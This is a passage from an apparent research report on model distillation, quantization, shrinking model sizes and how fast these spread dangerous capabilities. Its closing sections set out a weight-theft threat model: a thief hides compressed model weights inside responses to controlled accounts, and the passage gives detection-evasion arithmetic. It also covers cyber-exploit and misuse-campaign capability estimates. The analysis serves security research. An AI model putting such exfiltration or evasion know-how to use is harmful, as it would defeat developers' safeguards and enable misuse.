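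R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, so the 32-billion-parameter student came within about 7 points of a model 21 times its size. DeepSeek also tried to produce the same ability without a teacher by training the student's base model with over 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct attempts. The resulting model scored only 47.0%.

The student had learned some of its mathematics before it was trained on R1's output. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that 920 examples from R1 raised the same base model's score on AIME 2024 from 16.8% to 61.2%. So few examples cannot contain much mathematics, and before distillation the base model could already solve 46.9% of the problems at least once in eight tries. Much of the gain therefore probably came from using existing knowledge more reliably. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) found a similar pattern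 in smaller models. On two easier tests, the undistilled models nearly caught up with the distilled ones when both had dozens of tries. On the harder AIME 2026, a 4-billion-parameter student stayed clearly ahead, which suggests that distillation had added some new ability.

A copier therefore benefits from a good base model as well as a good teacher, and developers publish many capable base models.

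On-policy distillation later outperformed reinforcement learning with about a tenth of the compute. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compared the two methods on an 8-billion-parameter model that had already gone through ordinary distillation and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800.

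AIME has only 30 questions a year, so small differences in score mean little. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports scores from 60% to 80% in repeated runs of the 32-billion-parameter R1 student on the 2024 exam. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), further reinforcement learning brought a version of this student to 79.7%, level with R1. A tie on one exam this small is weak evidence that the two models are equally good at mathematics.

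### Software and terminal tasks

Distillation has so far brought smaller gains in agentic work than in mathematics. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-OPD*, distilled the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 into the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, which was already a capable coding agent. The student tried to fix problems in real software repositories, and the teacher graded every token it wrote. The student's score rose from 57.9% to as much as 61.7% on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, and from 35.9% to as much as 39.4% on the harder SWE-bench Pro. The teacher scored 76.2% and 51.4% on these benchmarks in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026). The two papers ran the models with different surrounding software, but if their results are roughly comparable, distillation closed only about a fifth of the gap between student and teacher.

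He and colleagues also tried having the teacher grade one fixed set of the student's attempts instead of new ones throughout training. This still improved the student and took only 416 GPU-hours, equivalent to 13 hours on 32 GPUs.

Training the same student on the teacher's text lowered its scores by 1.4 to 3.1 points, but He and colleagues had deliberately kept the teacher's failed attempts in the training data. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) revisited four published comparisons and found that on-policy distillation had a considerably smaller advantage when the text-trained students got well-chosen settings and only successful examples. In its own tests, the two approaches were almost equally accurate, but the on-policy one took 15 to 23 times as many GPU-hours. Those tests merged models that shared a starting point, so they are weaker evidence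 about distilling a large model into a small one. Still, an outsider who has only a closed model's text may lose little if they can check the answers and discard the bad ones.

*What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared four teachers by training students on text alone. Each teacher supplied 8,100 records of successful attempts at the same tasks in a computer terminal. The table gives scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of terminal tasks.

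| Teacher | Teacher's own score | 8-billion-parameter student | 32-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 10.5% | 20.6% |

The teacher with the lowest score of its own was the best teacher. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how the teachers worked. DeepSeek-V3.2 often inspected files before changing them and checked the results afterwards, while Claude Opus 4.6 took fewer steps and recorded less of its reasoning. When the researchers kept the larger student from learning the inspection steps, its score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%. A 32-billion-parameter student trained on 15,300 records scored 24.3%, about seven times its score before training but still far below all four teachers.

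### When distillation beats direct training

Busbridge and colleagues studied this question with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens of training text. They fitted a formula for the student's loss in predicting ordinary text, where lower is better:

L(student) = L(teacher) + G × (A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β)^γ

N is the number of parameters in the student and D is the number of tokens used to distil it. G depends on how good the teacher is compared with what the student could achieve by ordinary training, and the other letters are constants fitted to the experiments. A bigger student or more text brings the student closer to the teacher. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss.

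Distillation is more efficient than direct training under two conditions. First, the student's training budget has to be below a limit, which rises with the student's size, because direct training always catches up with enough data and compute. Second, the teacher has to exist already or be useful for something else. A developer who has no teacher and wants only one small model does better to train it directly.

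Someone copying an existing model meets the second condition because another developer has already paid for the teacher, but the copier still has to pay to run it. By the usual rule of thumb, training a 30-billion-parameter student on one trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Getting probabilities for the same text from a teacher that uses all of its one trillion parameters for each token takes another 2 × 10^24 FLOP, about 11 times as much. A mixture-of-experts teacher that uses 50 billion parameters per token needs only 10^23 FLOP.

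The formula describes small models predicting English web text, so its exact limits can't be assumed to hold for frontier models or long reasoning, but Mistral's results agree with its general direction. The company pruned a 24-billion-parameter model, removing its least important layers and internal connections, and distilled the original into the resulting 14-billion-parameter model. It then pruned and distilled again to get models with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters. The three smaller models trained on 1 to 3 trillion tokens, not counting the original model's training, compared with 36 trillion for Qwen3. The 14-billion-parameter model still beat the Qwen3 model of that size on MATH, a set of competition problems (67.6% against 62.0%), and came within two points of it on a corrected version of MMLU.

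### When a stronger teacher helps less

Busbridge and colleagues found in their experiments that better teachers produced better students only up to a point, after which the students got worse. They call this the capacity gap. As a teacher improves, its probabilities reflect patterns that a small student cannot reproduce, so the difference between teacher and student grows. In the formula, G represents this effect and rises as the teacher's loss falls.

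Mistral saw the same effect at a larger scale. When it trained its 14-billion-parameter model to predict text, a 24-billion-parameter teacher worked better than the much stronger Mistral Medium 3. Medium 3 worked better in the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. Someone copying a frontier model may therefore gain more from it when refining a student that already has broad knowledge.

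Small students also have trouble learning long reasoning. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that models with up to 3 billion parameters did not consistently benefit from long chains of thought or from larger teachers. Mixing long and short examples helped, as did mixing examples from large and small teachers. Another remedy is to distill the large model into a medium-sized one first, and then distill that into the small one. The developers of a Korean model used an intermediate model about half the size of the original, according to *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026).

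### What students tend to lose

Mistral's base models retain some abilities better than others as model size decreases. TriviaQA and Natural Questions test factual recall, and MathVista tests mathematics with images.

| Test | Original, 24 billion | 14 billion | 8 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 55.8% | 67.6% | 62.6% | 60.1% |
| MMLU | 81.0% | 79.4% | 76.1% | 70.7% |
| TriviaQA | 79.3% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 59.2% |
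| Natural Questions | 34.4% | 29.9% | 25.8% | 21.9% |
| MathVista | 51.3% | 43.6% | 35.7% | 23.3% |

Even the smallest student beat the original on MATH, but its factual recall fell by a quarter to a third. The choice of teacher may be part of the reason. Mistral found that using a teacher already trained to follow instructions greatly improved a student's mathematics but hardly affected its knowledge. A smaller model also has less room for facts. At Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, a 24-billion-parameter model could hold up to 6 GB of facts, and a 3-billion-parameter model only 0.75 GB.

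Abilities that seem to transfer well can weaken on new material. DeepSeek trained R1 before the 2025 AIME appeared. R1 scored 75% on that exam, about 5 points lower than on the 2024 one. In the repeated runs from *Evaluation is All You Need*, the 32-billion-parameter student averaged about 71% on the 2024 exam and 57% on the 2025 one, so the gap between it and R1 grew from about 9 points to 18. The exact figures are uncertain because each exam has only 30 questions, but the 2024 exam alone would have made the student look closer to R1 than it was.

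A student model can give the same answers as its teacher and still be worse at judging its own certainty, recovering from errors or handling rare cases. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that developers should report such losses alongside the scores a student keeps. Wang cites tests of distilled code models whose performance under adversarial attack fell by up to 285% more than their teachers'. The students also behaved differently from their teachers in up to 62% of cases, which ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal.

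Heavy pruning can do damage that distillation does not repair. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) tested a public Llama model that had half its layers removed and was then trained by distillation on about 94 billion tokens. After some further training, it kept only 49% of the original model's score on school mathematics and 34% of its score on a programming test.

The training loss does not reliably reveal these problems. When He and colleagues used one version of reverse KL on a 106-billion-parameter student, its loss kept falling while its answers broke down into repetition.

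### Combining distillation and quantization

The savings in file size from distillation and quantization multiply. A trillion-parameter teacher at 16 bits takes up 2 TB. A 30-billion-parameter student at 4 bits takes up 15 GB. The student has about 33 times fewer parameters and uses 4 times fewer bits for each, so its file is about 133 times smaller.

| Parameters | Size at 16 bits | Size at 4 bits | Total reduction at 4 bits |
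|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 2 TB | 500 GB | 4× |
| 100 billion | 200 GB | 50 GB | 40× |
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB | 133× |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | 500× |

At a more realistic 4.5 bits per parameter, the 30-billion-parameter student takes up 17 GB, a 119× reduction. The larger model's starting file size affects the ratio more. Kimi K2 Thinking, also a trillion-parameter model, was released at 594 GB, which is only about 35 times the size of that student.

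The losses from distillation and quantization can also add up. Quantization does more damage to small models and to models trained on a lot of text for their size, and distilled students are often both. Quantization-aware distillation can reduce the damage. Anyone relying on a 4-bit student still needs to test that version, since it may score lower than the 16-bit one.

A ratio such as 133× measures how much smaller the model needed for a task has become only if the student does that task as well as the teacher. Mistral's 3-billion-parameter model fully replaces an original eight times its size for solving MATH problems, but it is no replacement for recalling facts. Someone who needs the original's knowledge still has to obtain the larger file or find the facts elsewhere.

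## How fast capable models are shrinking

New models need fewer parameters each year to reach a given level of ability, partly because of distillation and partly because of better data and training methods. On common benchmarks, the number needed falls by about a factor of ten a year. The largest open-weight models have grown over the same period, so the newest capabilities still come in very large files.

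### Fewer parameters for the same score

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) measured the trend using results for over 5,000 downloadable models on a public Hugging Face leaderboard. Puri averaged each model's scores on six tests covering reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. For each date and target score, Puri then took the models that beat the target and found the size that separates the smallest quarter of them from the rest. With a target of 35%, that size fell about tenfold in a year. It also fell sharply for the other targets, which ranged from 30% to 50%, and for each test separately.

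The best model on the leaderboard averaged only 52%, so we can learn little about frontier abilities from these results. They are also old, since the newest Llama models in the data are from the 3.3 release of December 2024, and the year Puri measured therefore probably ended in early 2025. The measure can fall just because people upload more small models that beat the target, even if the smallest of them is no smaller than before. Puri also acknowledges that developers may have tuned models to the tests.

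*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), from a group at Tsinghua University in Beijing, arrived at a similar rate with a different measure:

capability density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

A model's density is the smallest number of parameters a reference model would need to perform as well, divided by the number the model actually has. A 4-billion-parameter model that matches a 12-billion-parameter reference model therefore has a density of 3. The highest density among open base models doubled about every 3.3 months, according to an estimate based on 29 models that was published in a journal in November 2025 and is described in *Condensing Law of Security Information* (Tan, Cui and colleagues, 2026). *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Over a year, these rates reduce the parameters needed for a given score by factors of about 12 and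 11.

The close match with Puri's figure is weaker support than it seems, because both studies used open models from overlapping periods and popular public benchmarks. The Tsinghua group notes that the rate depends on which benchmarks and reference models it uses. A small model tuned to those benchmarks would have a high measured density without being more useful.

Some of the shrinkage makes later quantization harder. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that training data per active parameter in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues found that models trained on more data per parameter lose more performance when quantized, so the combined reduction from the tenfold yearly trend and the 4× saving of 4-bit storage may be less than the product of the two.

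### Rare facts still need parameters

The trend does not extend to everything a model can do. Li tested recall with 1,400 questions, many of them about obscure facts such as the founding year of a little-known university. A model cannot work out such facts by reasoning, so it has to store them. Among 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, size alone explained 91% of the variation in scores.

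If the densing law held for factual knowledge, a model of a fixed size would answer 1.3 percentage points more of the questions correctly each month, or about 15 points a year. Across 100 models with known release dates, Li measured a gain of 0.1 points a month, too small to distinguish from zero. Benjamin and Lawrence reran an earlier version of the analysis and judged about 9% of the questions to be ambiguous or wrongly marked, but the trend stayed flat in every check they made. They interpret this as a limit on the densing law's scope, since models of a given size did improve at tasks such as programming.

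Someone who wants a large model's store of rare facts therefore cannot simply wait for a small model that holds them all.

### What fits on one graphics card

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models able to run on a single top gaming card matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, cost under $2,500. For example, the 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, in July 2025, while OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024. Epoch AI cautions that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks.

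The estimate also depends on quantization. A 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 GB at 16 bits per parameter and 16 GB at 4 bits, while the card has 32 GB of memory. Anyone running the model on that card therefore has to accept any loss of accuracy from compression.

The company blog post *Agentic attacks can now be done at the price of a laptop* describes a version of Qwen3.8-27B that takes up 17 GB at 4 bits and runs on a laptop. In August 2026 it scored 51 on an index of agentic work from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model released earlier that year. This suggests a lag of only a few months, but the result is from a single index and was reported by a company with a security business.

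In a talk at the 2026 AI Engineer World's Fair, Ahmad Osman predicted a longer wait for the abilities of GLM-5.2, one of the largest open-weight models of mid-2026. Osman expects a new model with those abilities to fit on an RTX 5090 graphics card in late 2027, and calls this forecast conservative. GLM-5.2 is roughly level with closed models from the winter of 2025–26, so a model with its abilities would by then be almost two years behind the frontier.

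A small model can also make up for some of its size by using more computing time. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites a method in which a model generates many candidate answers and combines them over several rounds. With this method, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. *Position* adds that extra computing time can substitute for size only within limits. The model file stays small, but each answer takes longer or needs more chips.

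### Equal scores, unequal danger

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested GLM-5.2 soon after the Chinese company Z.ai released the model in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares it with closed models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
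|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 99.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in public software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 80.1 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench | Building attacks from known browser flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 57.2 |

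The three models score almost the same on science questions and mathematics, but Mythos Preview scores more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. This test gives a model 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and awards points according to how much control over the program its attack achieves.

One reason for the difference is that every model scores over 90% on the easier tests, so those tests can no longer show how far apart the models are. Contamination, where test material has leaked into the training data, may be another. GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.8 by 12 points on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and by 19 on PortBench, which CAISI has kept private. The two tests use different tasks, so contamination may not explain all of the gap. Z.ai's own results put GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on an uncontaminated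 software test.

Quantization is an unlikely cause. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits per parameter, apparently the version Z.ai serves its customers, and reproduced the company's results on two benchmarks.

Kimi K3 shows the same split. It came close to the best closed models of mid-2026 on long software tasks, but it was significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber work, according to the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

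UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where an attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks than short tasks, and the networks had no active defenders. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

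Epoch AI's 2026 estimates of how far open-weight models lag the frontier also vary with the task. In May, Epoch estimated an average lag of four months on its general capability index. In October, it estimated a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, using the newer GLM-5.3. A general benchmark can therefore understate how far an open-weight model lags the frontier at cyber attacks.

A model well behind the frontier can still be dangerous. When developers publish the source code of a security fix before users receive the update, the fix can reveal the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

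### Harmful work within reach of small models

GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are far too large for a gaming graphics card. To find out what an attacker could do with consumer hardware, Puri estimated how much computing power four kinds of campaign would need, using real cases to set the scale. One was a network of 13,000 fake accounts that posted about 65,000 messages on Twitter around the Brexit referendum. The others were email fraud against a company of about 1,000 employees, phone scams with cloned voices, and the mass production of fake nude images for extortion.

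Puri divided each campaign into pieces of text, speech or images, and measured what it took to generate each kind on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip from 2017. Puri then simulated thousands of variations with different message lengths, time limits and language models of 2 to 30 billion parameters. One V100 or one Apple M2 Ultra could handle most of the resulting range, and neither chip was under export control. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would have been enough for the highest estimates.

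A rough calculation supports this for the Twitter campaign. At 100 tokens per message, 65,000 messages total 6.5 million tokens. A 30-billion-parameter model needs about 60 billion operations per token, or 3.9 × 10^17 in total. A chip performing 10 trillion operations per second would finish in about 11 hours, while the real campaign lasted two weeks.

These figures show that an attacker could afford to generate the material, but not that the campaign would work. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models under 30 billion parameters are good enough. The email simulation also assumes that the attacker has already broken into the company's accounts, which may be the hardest part. Puri does cite some direct evidence on persuasion, from a study in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters wrote political messages as persuasive as those of many larger models.

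Puri also argues that limits on computing power strict enough to stop such campaigns would disrupt ordinary business and research, because common workloads need more than the campaigns do. The claim that this holds for all five workloads in the study looks wrong. Puri puts a day of call-centre transcription at 10^13 to 10^14 operations, while even the smallest version of the Twitter campaign would take about 10^16. The argument does hold for heavier workloads, such as training a recommendation engine, which takes 10^18 to 10^19 operations.

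Small models do better at finding software flaws than the results on building attacks might suggest. The security company AISLE gave eight models the code containing a flaw that Mythos Preview had found in the FreeBSD operating system. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight detected it, including one with 3.6 billion active parameters. In AISLE's *System Over Model*, a simple program used models of that size to scan whole codebases without being told where to look. It found the same flaw in repeated tests, along with new ones that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed.

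AISLE sells its own flaw-finding system, so it has an interest in showing that the system around a model matters more than the model. The figure of 3.6 billion parameters matches OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model that uses that many for each token but has about 21 billion in its file. The full model still fits easily on a gaming card. An attacker who finds a flaw must still turn it into an attack, and ExploitBench measures that later work.

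There is less evidence on biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the US models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. The test did not score accuracy, so it cannot show whether the answers would help anyone. Model size may also be a poor guide to capability in biology, where a specialised tool can matter more than a general language model. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) note in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that the protein predictor AlphaFold took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3.

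### The largest models keep growing

DeepSeek-R1 was released in January 2025 with 671 billion parameters. Kimi K2 Thinking followed in November with 1 trillion, DeepSeek V4-Pro in April 2026 with 1.6 trillion, and Kimi K3 in July with 2.8 trillion, a fourfold rise in 18 months. Even in its compressed release, K3 takes up more space than R1 would at 16 bits per parameter (1.3 TB).

Developers rarely disclose the sizes of their closed models. Li estimated them from the obscure facts each model knows, and at first put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence removed flawed questions, corrected the scoring, and got 1.5 trillion. They say the sixfold difference suggests the method is unreliable, and they don't present either figure as the true size. Li's revised paper gives ranges from about a third of each estimate to about three times it.

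Those two estimates imply files of 3 TB and 19 TB at 16 bits per parameter, or 0.75 TB and 4.9 TB at 4 bits. Closed frontier models probably take up terabytes at full precision, but it is unclear whether they are still growing. Epoch AI lists 1.8 trillion parameters for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so GPT-5.5 would be slightly smaller than that model on the lower estimate.

### The access effect and the performance effect

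Pilz and colleagues explain how capabilities can spread to smaller actors while the leaders stay ahead. In their model, money buys computing operations, and operations buy performance:

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b)

Here, i is the investment in dollars, b is the number of operations, and p is the performance of the trained model. Better hardware improves f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. As either improves, a given performance costs less, and a given budget buys more performance. Pilz and colleagues call these the access effect and the performance effect, respectively.

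Suppose training a model with some dangerous capability costs $1 billion today. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach the same capability falls about sixfold each year. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling of AI chips' computing power per dollar about every two years, or a factor of 1.4 a year. Together, these trends reduce the cost about 8.5-fold each year. The last two columns show what it would cost today to get the performance that fixed budgets of $10 million and $1 billion would buy each year.

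| Years from now | Cost of the capability | What $10 million buys | What $1 billion buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $10 million | $1 billion |
| 1 | $118 million | $85 million | $8.5 billion |
| 2 | $14 million | $720 million | $72 billion |
| 3 | $1.6 million | $6.1 billion | $610 billion |

The smaller developer reaches the capability after about 26 months. By then the larger one can train a model that would cost $100 billion today, so its lead in effective investment is still a hundredfold. Someone with $100,000 would reach the capability after a little over four years.

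The example assumes fixed budgets and equal access to new methods. Pilz and colleagues point out that in practice the largest developers raise their spending faster than others and keep some advances to themselves, and that both widen their lead. Using a model also gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year.

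Larger developers' lead matters less on tasks where ability beyond a certain level brings little benefit, because they gain little from further progress while smaller developers catch up. Models may be close to that level at writing political messages, if small models already write them as persuasively as large ones.

People who use published weights avoid the training cost entirely. In the example, a developer with $10 million waits 26 months, but UK AISI's results imply that anyone able to run a large open-weight model waited only four to seven months for the cyber capabilities of the most advanced closed models.

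### How long a limit on size lasts

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of the time that a limit on model size can buy. Suppose that a capability first appears in a model with N parameters, that a control keeps some group from obtaining or running models with more than S parameters, and that the size needed for the capability shrinks by a factor g each year. The control then holds for

T = ln(N ÷ S) ÷ ln(g) years

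The table assumes that a capability first appears at one trillion parameters and that a group is limited to models with 32 billion. The last column gives the time lost if the limit is on bytes rather than parameters and the group learns to store models in a quarter of the space.

| Yearly shrinkage (g) | Time until the capability fits | Time lost to 4× compression |
|---|---|---|
| 12× | 17 months | 7 months |
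| 10× | 18 months | 7 months |
| 4× | 30 months | 12 months |
| 2× | 60 months | 24 months |

If models shrink tenfold each year, going from 16 bits per parameter to 4 shortens the 18 months by 7. The group can save those bits only once, whereas the yearly shrinkage continues. Making the limit four times stricter would restore the 7 months.

The value of g is uncertain, because the tenfold rate comes from public benchmarks. The gap between GLM-5.2's science and exploit scores suggests that models with dangerous capabilities may shrink more slowly, and Li's results suggest that the model size needed to recall rare facts hardly shrinks at all. The time starts when the first model gains the capability, which may be well before its developer notices. It ends early if someone publishes or steals a smaller model with the same capability.

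Such a control delays each capability but does not stop it, so its value depends on what others do with the extra time. UK AISI describes the lag in cyber capabilities as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. Pilz and colleagues likewise suggest using advanced models to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a very capable protein predictor might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model.

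## How compression shortens the theft of weights over a network

A thief who has broken into a developer's servers still has to copy the weights out before anyone notices. In January 2026, Brown and colleagues modelled this kind of theft and measured how much a thief could compress the weights first. They concluded that compression of 16× to 100× could shorten a theft from months to days. Their experiments roughly support the lower end of that range for one small model, but no test of a compressed model's abilities comes near the upper end.

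### What a thief can tolerate

A thief can compress stolen weights with methods that are too slow or too damaging to the model for everyday use. A company that compresses a model for its customers needs the result to work well as it is, and its chips must decode the weights quickly for every token. The thief decodes the file only once, can take weeks to do it, and can retrain the damaged model afterwards.

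A thief who relies on extreme compression needs more computing power. RAND's list of what a thief needs besides the weights included hardware for running the model, but this thief also needs hardware for training, which takes several times as much memory. Brown and colleagues count such a theft as successful only if the thief's total compute stays below some fraction of the original training compute.

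It is unclear how much compute a thief would need to retrain a stolen frontier model. Retraining the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 on 1 billion tokens takes about 9 × 10^18 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. For a model that uses all of its 1.8 trillion parameters for each token, the same billion tokens would take about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.005% of the compute for original training on 20 trillion tokens. If the number of tokens has to grow in proportion to the model, retraining would take about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 6% of the original compute, which is more than many thieves could obtain.

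### The arithmetic of a slow theft

In the scenario, the thief controls the servers that run a model and also a large number of customer accounts. Pieces of the weights leave the data centre inside the model's responses to those accounts. The number of days this takes is

T = M ÷ (r × E × N × s)

| Term | Meaning | Value used by Brown and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| M | Size of the weights in bits | 2.88 × 10^13 (1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits) |
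| r | Compression ratio | 32, or 1 without compression |
| E | Output that each account receives per day, in bits | 240,000 for text alone |
| N | Number of accounts the thief controls | 200,000 |
| s | Share of the output that can carry stolen data unnoticed | 0.1 |

The value of E is based on an assumed ten pages of 500 words a day. For N, Brown and colleagues start from 100 million daily users and assume that a provider would easily notice a thief who controlled more than 0.2% of them.

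With text alone, the thief can extract 240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 = 4.8 × 10^9 bits a day, or 600 MB. The full 3.6 TB would take 6,000 days, or over 16 years. Compressing the weights 32× shrinks the file to about 113 GB and shortens the theft to 188 days.

If the developer has a fixed chance p of detecting the thief each day, the chance that the thief finishes first is

success = (1 − p)^T

Brown and colleagues set p at 0.1%. The table gives the results for four kinds of service, assuming one image a day for each account, and half an hour each of audio and video where the service offers them.

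| Output of the service | Time at 16 bits | Time at 32× compression | Success at 16 bits | Success at 32× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 188 days | 0.2% | 83% |
| Text and images | 118 days | 3.7 days | 89% | 99.6% |
| Text, images and voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours | 99.4% | Almost 100% |
| Text, images, voice and video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The type of output affects how long the theft takes even more than compression does. Adding one image a day multiplies the traffic by 51, while compression makes the file 32 times smaller. The lower rows apply only if images, sound and video leave through the same servers that hold the language model's weights. If the developer generates them on separate systems, the thief's rate falls back towards the rate for text.

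Compression by a factor of r divides the exponent T by r, so the new chance of success is the r-th root of the old one. For text alone, this makes a hopeless attempt likely to succeed. With images, the attempt was already likely to succeed, and compression reduces the chance of failure from 11% to 0.4%.

### How far the experiments support 32×

A compression ratio of 32× means half a bit per parameter, slightly below the lowest rate at which Brown and colleagues tested a model's knowledge. They describe it as an extreme setting at which some performance remains. The table gives scores on MMLU, where random guessing scores 25%, and log loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

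| Model | Bits per parameter | Compression ratio | MMLU | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, original | 16 | 1× | 56.5% | 3.28 |
| Retrained on 1 billion tokens | 2.03 | 8× | 55.5% | 3.33 |
| | 1.15 | 14× | 54.9% | 3.69 |
| | 0.58 | 28× | 48.4% | 4.27 |
| Qwen2-7B, original | 16 | 1× | 70.5% | 2.55 |
| Retrained on 50 million tokens | 3.01 | 5× | 65.5% | 2.81 |
| | 2.26 | 7× | 61.2% | 3.16 |
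| | 1.5 | 11× | 48.5% | 3.22 |

Anyone who checks these figures against the original paper will find its row labels reversed. The "low compression" row holds the results for the fewest bits, which is the heaviest compression, and the "high compression" row holds those for the most bits. Read literally, the labels would mean that a model improves as it loses more of its data.

The smaller model kept 95% of its margin over guessing at 14× compression and 74% at 28×. At 28×, the probability it gave to the correct next token of web text also fell by about 63% on average. The larger model, with much less retraining, kept only 52% of its margin at 11×, so the 32× assumption has no support from any model above 1.5 billion parameters.

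The thief's special method also offers little advantage at milder compression. At about 3 bits per parameter, Qwen2-7B scored 65.5% with the thief's method and 65.6% with the ordinary method, AQLM. At 2.26 bits, the two were within a point of each other. The gap was large only at 1.5 bits, where the thief's method scored 48.5% and AQLM scored 34.0%.

Brown and colleagues found another sign of a practical limit in Pythia-70m, a research model with 70 million parameters. As they removed bits, its performance after retraining began to worsen sharply at about 0.5 to 0.6 bits per parameter. Larger Pythia models showed no such clear turning point. The 32× setting is right at the turning point for Pythia-70m, and nobody knows where the limit lies for a model with 1.8 trillion parameters.

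The claimed compression ratios have grown faster than this evidence. In an earlier workshop version, *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, Brown and Mazeika claimed only up to 16×. A ratio of 100× would leave 0.16 bits per parameter, less than a third of the lowest rate in the MMLU tests. The most extreme figure, 160× for Llama-3-70B, is based only on the raw error in the weights.

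Other researchers have worked below 1 bit per weight with methods that keep the model compressed while it runs. *UltraSketchLLM* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reaches 0.5 bits per weight, or 32× compression, and calls the loss of performance tolerable. *BTC-LLM* (2025) reports that a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model performed 5% better at 0.8 bits than with an earlier method of this kind. These results make very small files more plausible, but we can't tell from an improvement over an earlier method how much of the original model's ability remains.

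Large models may hold up better. The biggest model in *K2-Horizon* has 375 billion parameters and lost almost nothing on three tests when its developers stored the weights at 4 bits. When they also rounded the numbers that pass between layers, it lost 0.7 points, still far less than the family's smallest models lost at 4 bits. But going from 4 bits to half a bit is a long extrapolation, and the tests are short.

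### Results with less compression

The main conclusion does not need 32×. The next table applies the same formula to the same 1.8-trillion-parameter model at rates with better evidence.

| Bits per parameter | Days, text | Success, text | Days, text and images | Success, text and images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6,000 | 0.2% | 118 | 89% |
| 8 | 3,000 | 5% | 59 | 94% |
| 4.5 | 1,688 | 18% | 33 | 97% |
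| 1.15 | 431 | 65% | 8.5 | 99.2% |
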